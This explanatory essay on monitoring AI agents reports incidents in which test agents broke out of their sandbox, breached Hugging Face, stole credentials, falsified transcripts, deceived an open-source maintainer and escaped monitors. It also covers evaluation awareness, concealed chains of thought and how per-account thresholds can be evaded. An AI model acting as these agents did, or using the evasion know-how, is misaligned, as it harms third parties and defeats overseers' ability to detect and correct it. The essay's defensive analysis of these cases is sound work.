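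Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They also created a new administrator account.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

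In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. But according to the later timeline, the alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and it concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

### Failing to detect and failing to act

The warnings in May and June reached people at OpenAI, but the agents kept running. A more sensitive detector would not have fixed this. In July, responders repaired the server but did not address the communication between agents, which soon resumed on the replacement server.

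The period after July 8 looks more like a failure to detect. Agents had unauthorized internet access for more than 11 days before the alert on July 19, and OpenAI's timeline lists no internal alert in between.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27. They may have thought a port sweep was part of the test, since ExploitGym tasks involve attacking software. To avoid that mistake, staff needed to know which machines the agent was allowed to attack and to treat any attempt to reach others as a reason to stop the run.

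### Would a model-based monitor have caught it?

OpenAI already monitored its employees' coding agents and many training runs, but the monitors that read agents' chains of thought were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible because the agents often wrote down what they were doing and why it was wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives several examples in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

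The number of agents would also have helped. Three hours after the first message on the main message board, 53 agents had posted there. If a monitor had only a 10 percent chance of flagging each agent, and its misses were independent, the chance that it would flag at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵³ ≈ 99.6 percent

It is optimistic to assume that a monitor's misses are independent, because a monitor that mistook the message board for a legitimate part of the test could have missed all 53 agents for the same reason.

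However, OpenAI's test was retrospective. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve the monitor's recall on the kinds of behavior that occurred in the incident. We therefore can't infer from the result how well the early-July monitor would have done, or how well the current one would detect a different kind of incident. In Canale's simulation, detection was much worse for unfamiliar attacks.

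OpenAI also gives no false positive rate for the test. ExploitGym agents are supposed to plan attacks, so many harmless runs would contain reasoning that looks alarming out of context. If the monitor had paged staff about hundreds of those runs, they might have overlooked the alert for the real case.

The monitor would also have given only modest advance warning. An alert just over a day before the first data left Hugging Face could have come as late as July 10, two days after the agents regained internet access. Staff had received actual warnings about six weeks, 14 days and 6 days before the breach. The monitor's main advantage would have been clarity, since an agent's written plan to attack another company is harder to dismiss than a port sweep.

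### What METR and Redwood Research found

METR's investigation doesn't settle whether OpenAI's claim is right. OpenAI and METR agreed that it wouldn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. But METR's findings do help judge how hard the agents would have been to monitor.

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. Of the 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90 percent took part in it. As with Vaid's cheating teams, comparing these agents with one another would have failed, but comparing them with the thousands that never found the board would have given a much stronger signal.

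METR also found that some agents had falsified parts of the record a monitor would read. The agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained falsified actions. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' preparations remained visible in the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved the task. They seemed uninterested in falsifying their chains of thought.

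OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that an agent's trace is accurate once the agent has broken out of its environment. Network logs stored where the agent can't change them would provide a separate check.

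The investigation also showed how hard it is to use models to read long traces. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of the material. One analysis missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

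In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's review didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second review, another copy of the model said the first might have made the behavior sound too concerning. One of its reasons was that other agents on the message board had approved the behavior.

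METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Routine monitoring should cost much less, because a monitor only has to detect that something is wrong, while METR was reconstructing a complicated series of events. But a monitor that treats another agent's approval as permission could fail at detection too.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive.

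On June 27, the run continued because nobody had decided that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, being unsure is itself a reason for staff to pause a run.

If the rule had applied to the July 19 alert and staff had been paged immediately, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. But the rule may not have covered that alert, because OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its chain-of-thought monitors, and a different security tool raised the alert.

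The rule also depends on what counts as a false positive. On June 27, staff correctly identified the source of the port sweep as an ExploitGym run. Someone in the same position might decide that this explains the alert and let the run continue. OpenAI is writing more specific rules for when staff must escalate and who can stop a run. Its list of possible triggers includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. These triggers would cover what staff saw in June.

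False alarms could also make the rule harder to follow. If OpenAI ran 30,000 agents in a test and the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for 0.1 percent of them, staff would have to clear about 30 alerts, each within 30 minutes, or pause work that was probably harmless.

Even a prompt pause may come too late if the first alert arrives during the attack. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first extracted data from Hugging Face's server. The rule would have prevented this only if an earlier sign, such as the unauthorized internet access, had triggered the page to staff. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if staff don't respond, and in the long term it aims to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

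### The alerts at the UK's AI Security Institute

AISI's incident also began with an ordinary security alert. On the morning of July 28, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff reviewed the activity of the agent, which was running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and found that it had tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It had also created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

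Unlike at OpenAI, being online was not a violation, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The evidence was easier to interpret than a port sweep, because a proposal to add malicious code to a stranger's project could not be part of the test.

The agents' unauthorized activity had begun on July 25, however, so it had already gone on for up to three days. The alert also depended on the agent's use of Tor to get around some of the restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. If the agent had deceived the maintainer over an ordinary connection, this alert might never have fired.

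The security alert prompted AISI to examine all 122 runs of the test, using automated scanning and expert review. It found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff learned from the traces what had happened and which other runs were affected. AISI says that monitoring the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner, and it is now adding such monitoring.

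AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a less serious case that followed the same pattern. A configuration mistake had made a hacking test impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

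In the same study, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on chains of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that AISI classified as cheating, because it chooses when to reason in writing. OpenAI's retrospective test was easier for its monitor because the agents involved were unusually explicit.

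### Why the incidents don't give detection rates

These cases show that ordinary security tools can catch agents without a behavioral profile of each one. They don't show how often this works, because organizations write incident reports only about misbehavior they have found. They also don't show whether anomaly detection works better than a model reading the trace, because neither OpenAI nor AISI had a suitable model-based monitor watching these tests as they ran.

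The agents were also easier to notice than many company agents would be. They were working on hacking tasks with some safeguards turned off, and their misbehavior involved port sweeps, unusual permission requests and Tor. An invoice agent that sends a few extra customer records through an approved email account would produce none of these signals.

Searching old traces can uncover some of the missing cases. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behavior it may have overlooked. In its review, OpenAI has already found that agents in other tests used publicly exposed credentials to get into a few more accounts on outside services.

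## Monitoring an agent that knows it is monitored

The agents that broke into Hugging Face often wrote down what they were doing, which made them easier to understand than an agent trying to avoid notice. A capable agent may know or guess that software is monitoring it. Employees usually know they are monitored because their company tells them, partly in the hope that they will behave better.

### Deterrence

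Deterring a calculating thief takes some chance of detection and a penalty large enough to matter:

expected loss = chance of detection × cost of detection

Suppose a sales manager could sell the customer list for $20,000, but would lose $150,000 in pay and future work if the company found out. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $30,000, which is more than the manager would gain. Facade would have had 20 percent recall in Google's test if reviewers had caught three of the 15 volunteers. A detector that misses most insiders may still deter some of them, especially since employees don't know how much it misses.

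It is hard to measure how often monitoring deters theft, because a theft that never happens leaves no log. If alerts fall after a company announces monitoring, employees may be stealing less or hiding it better. Tests of detectors don't measure deterrence either, because Google's volunteers had instructions to look for sensitive files, and the insiders in the CERT dataset follow their scripts whatever the risk.

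An agent has no salary or career to lose. A company can stop one copy of the invoice agent, but the other 199 continue, and there is no evidence that they would take this as a warning. The closest equivalent to punishment is training, in which developers reward some behavior and penalize other behavior. This can change what later versions do, but penalizing a model for bad reasoning can lead it to hide its intent.

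An agent might behave better when it expects to be checked, so a company could monitor every run or sample runs in a way the agent can't predict. But if an agent behaves well only when it believes someone is watching, and it can tell when nobody is, its monitored runs would give a misleading picture of the rest.

Telling an agent about a monitor can also reduce the evidence available to that monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra shortened its chain of thought disproportionately after learning that a monitor would read it. As a result, a monitor that saw only the reasoning sometimes had too little information to detect misbehavior. Employees who know that the company reads their email may likewise write less, but UEBA relies mainly on what they do.

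### What a threshold still guarantees

Some limits hold even if the agent knows exactly how the detector works. The claims employee who reads an average of 40 files a day triggers an alert above 76. An agent with the same baseline can read at most 36 extra files a day without triggering an alert, whether or not the company understands its intentions.

The guarantee holds only if the log records every read, the threshold stays fixed, and someone acts on the alert. A rolling baseline would rise along with the agent's activity. The figure of 36 applies only if the agent keeps doing its ordinary work. If it neglected that work, all 76 reads could be harmful.

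The allowance also applies to each account separately. If 500 copies of the agent each read 36 extra files a day, together they read 18,000 extra files a day without triggering an alert on any individual account. An employee would have to recruit 499 colleagues to do the same, but copies of one model may all respond alike to the same instruction or opportunity.

The company can close most of this gap by adding up the reads of all the copies. Together they average 500 × 40 = 20,000 files a day. If their daily counts vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is the individual standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of copies:

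12 × √500 ≈ 268

In the pooled total, random variation across the 500 accounts partly cancels out, while small increases in the same direction add up. A threshold three standard deviations above the pooled mean therefore allows about 805 extra reads across all the copies, compared with 18,000 under the individual thresholds.

Copies of an agent rarely vary independently, because month-end or a new customer makes all of them busier. If σ is each copy's standard deviation, N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, then:

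standard deviation of the total = σ × √(N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

With a correlation of only 0.1, this rises from 268 to about 1,914, and the allowance rises from 805 to about 5,700, still less than a third of 18,000. Adjusting for that day's number of invoices or claims would remove some of the shared variation and tighten the limit again.

The same reasoning applies over time. If daily file counts vary independently, a threshold on one account's 20-day total would allow about 161 extra files, compared with 720 over the same period under the daily threshold.

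Pooled limits can't replace individual ones, because a single copy that read 400 files would raise the day's total by only 360, well within the pooled allowance. Neither limit measures the value of the files, so an agent that needs only one trade secret can take it without exceeding either.

### When a model recognizes a test

A limit on an agent's current activity applies whether or not the agent behaves differently when observed. A baseline built in a test environment is more vulnerable because it depends on the agent behaving the same way in deployment. That may not happen if the model has evaluation awareness, which is a belief, correct or not, that it is being tested.

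UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) also describes this result. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

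Considering the possibility of a test is weaker than believing in it, and neither proves that the model changed its behavior. But suppose the thought does matter. If s is the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test, then:

overall misbehavior rate = s × rate when suspicious + (1 − s) × rate otherwise

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and 5 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, the measured misbehavior rate is about 0.3 percent. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of real runs, the rate there is about 4.5 percent, or 15 times higher.

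Running more tests doesn't remove this bias. If a company ran the invoice agent on 1,000 old invoices and the agent considered that it might be in a test in 96 percent of runs, only 40 runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. Even if the agent misbehaved at a rate of 5 percent in such runs, the company would have a 13 percent chance of seeing no misbehavior in those 40. An invoice task probably arouses less suspicion than an alignment evaluation, so the problem may be smaller in practice.

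Rates of evaluation awareness depend heavily on the setting. OpenAI had its models redo the final stage of 54,218 past coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. In tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by models, Astra's rate was 41 percent at one high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

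A model may recognize a test without writing about it, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. A score that high means the investigators connected the awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema notes that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or whether they became better or worse.

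An agent that knows it is monitored may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the researchers, since one would expect a model to behave better when tested. Some models may treat an obstacle in a test as part of a puzzle. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

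The AISI incident in July is a more serious example of the same problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Believing it was in a test did not make it careful, and its stated belief did not reliably explain its behavior.

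An agent that behaves differently in tests than in real use can spoil the baseline. If it double-checks everything in tests and works faster in real use, its ordinary work may trigger alerts. If it takes unusual risks in tests because it thinks the environment is artificial, those risks become part of its normal range. Collecting the baseline from early, closely supervised real work would reduce the mismatch, but there would be no baseline on the first day.

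### Reading what the agent writes

Model-based monitors don't need a baseline, but the most informative ones depend on the agent writing useful reasoning. Researchers call the broader property monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well one can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, based on its actions, outputs and other evidence.

In December 2025, the evidence was fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. They need cases in which the right answer about the agent's behavior is known, and there are three ways to create them:

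- Change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the agent's answer.
- Choose a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a certain theorem, and see whether the monitor can identify the steps the agent took.
- Choose a task whose result reveals what the agent did. If an agent passes the tests on an impossible programming task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

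Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these evaluations, scored the monitors with a measure that combines recall and the false positive rate:

score = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), and a perfect one scores 1. Like AUROC, the score does not depend on how often the agent misbehaves, so it allows a fair comparison between models but does not account for the base-rate problem.

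Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Agents were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned longer, and large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, did not make them materially harder to monitor. Extra thinking time also helped a weak monitor more when it could see the agent's reasoning, which is encouraging for trusted monitoring.

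A company could improve monitoring by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI found that such a model could match the performance of a larger model set to reason less and was easier to monitor, but required more computing. Asking the agent about its behavior afterwards also helped, though the reasoning it wrote before answering was more informative than the answers.

Earlier research by OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even after learning that they were being monitored. Later models have more control, which weakens the case for relying on their reasoning to detect misconduct. One test measures whether a model follows an instruction about its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and Astra in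 60.9 percent. Following such an instruction is harmless, but a model with this much control might also be able to leave evidence of misconduct out of its reasoning.

Astra's reasoning was also less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's when nobody had asked it to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when the chains were longer, but in some tests Astra wrote as if it had reached the answer independently when something else had influenced it.

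OpenAI has not seen Astra conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. The model apparently can't hide its reasoning when a task requires writing it out, so it may be able to evade monitoring only on tasks that need little written reasoning. This limit protects against evasion, but the range of such tasks is growing. 凤凰网科技 reports that Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models UK AISI had tested before was about six minutes. UK AISI also found that recent models could leave specified content out of their reasoning more reliably than older ones, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Long tasks may therefore remain easier to monitor than short ones.

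Developers can also weaken this evidence by mistake. OpenAI avoids scoring chains of thought in training, but it reported in 2026 that it had accidentally done so for several released models. They included GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI was using in March to monitor its coding agents. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

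Experts had expected some of this erosion. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a May report by the UK institute, drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and nonprofits. It identified more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse and concluded that it probably would without intervention. It described the chain of thought as the most informative signal available to monitors, but one under heavy pressure. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties they were tracking were weakening faster than they had expected.

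UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagreed about what would replace the chain of thought. Their disputes included whether future models will reason entirely in their internal activity, without any text to read, and whether companies can prevent harm by monitoring actions and blocking or reversing the suspicious ones. If companies can do this, losing the chain of thought would matter much less.

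### How far actions alone can go

Monitoring actions works best when the harmful action is obviously incriminating. An agent that deletes a company's backups has to send the command, whatever it writes beforehand. But when an agent deliberately does poor work, its actions may look like honest mistakes. Taylor and colleagues therefore describe action monitoring as a minimum for oversight that is not sufficient by itself.

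UK AISI's sandbox test suggests that newer models may be harder for monitors to catch. The researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The figure was 32 percent for a newer model that the institute identifies only by a code name.

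The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent (0.36 × 0.45) of all its runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it was following instructions when it tried to escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test shows what the model can do in a weak sandbox, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would try to escape in ordinary work.

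OpenAI's sabotage tests were more reassuring. The agent had to do a programming task and a hidden harmful one, and monitors that could see its actions caught far more sabotage than monitors that read only its reasoning. This reverses the ranking from December 2025, probably because sabotage involves more visible actions than being influenced by a hint does. The agent almost never evaded a specialized monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning. But OpenAI had set that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. Its production system, which has to identify the cases that justify paging the security team, sometimes failed to give sabotage the highest priority.

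Watching how colleagues react to an insider isn't a dependable substitute for watching the insider directly. In *HBEE*, Ferrel (2026) found that simulated colleagues suspected an insider played by a language model less than they suspected a randomly chosen innocent colleague. But the simulation failed its own calibration check because communication was spread far more evenly than in real email, so the result may not apply to actual companies.

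### Records outside the agent's control

An agent's trace is more trustworthy if other systems keep their own records of the same events. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads, although METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with their reasoning. A company that uses agents should therefore keep at least one set of logs that none of the agent's credentials can write to.

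The payments database, for example, can keep a log of every query. If the invoice agent's trace contains one query but the database recorded 12 under its credentials, the other 11 need an explanation. Software can make this comparison on the agent's first run, without a baseline and without reading its reasoning. The comparison would not catch a harmful query that appears in both records.

Credential use is another signal the agent can't easily avoid, because it needs a valid credential to reach a protected system. A company can issue a separate credential for each run and restrict it to the systems the task requires. Any use after the run ends, or from a different machine, is then suspicious whatever explanation the agent gives. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra received fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for most kinds of misbehavior but more for searching for credentials. In one case,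 Astra found a service's secret key while investigating duplicate notifications and used it to read messages as that service. The messaging system would log those reads under the service's name, so the company would also need to know which machine had used the key.

Network equipment outside the agent's machine can record where the agent connects. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an alert about a network connection exposed the agents' activity at UK AISI. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access that the institute introduced before resuming most of its tests.

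An invoice agent may need to contact only the file store, the payments database and the company's mail server, so the network can block and report any other connection attempt. But if the agent emails customer records to a thief, the network log shows only an ordinary connection to the mail server. To detect this, the company would need the mail server's record of the recipient and the attachment size, with sizes added up across all copies of the agent that can send mail.
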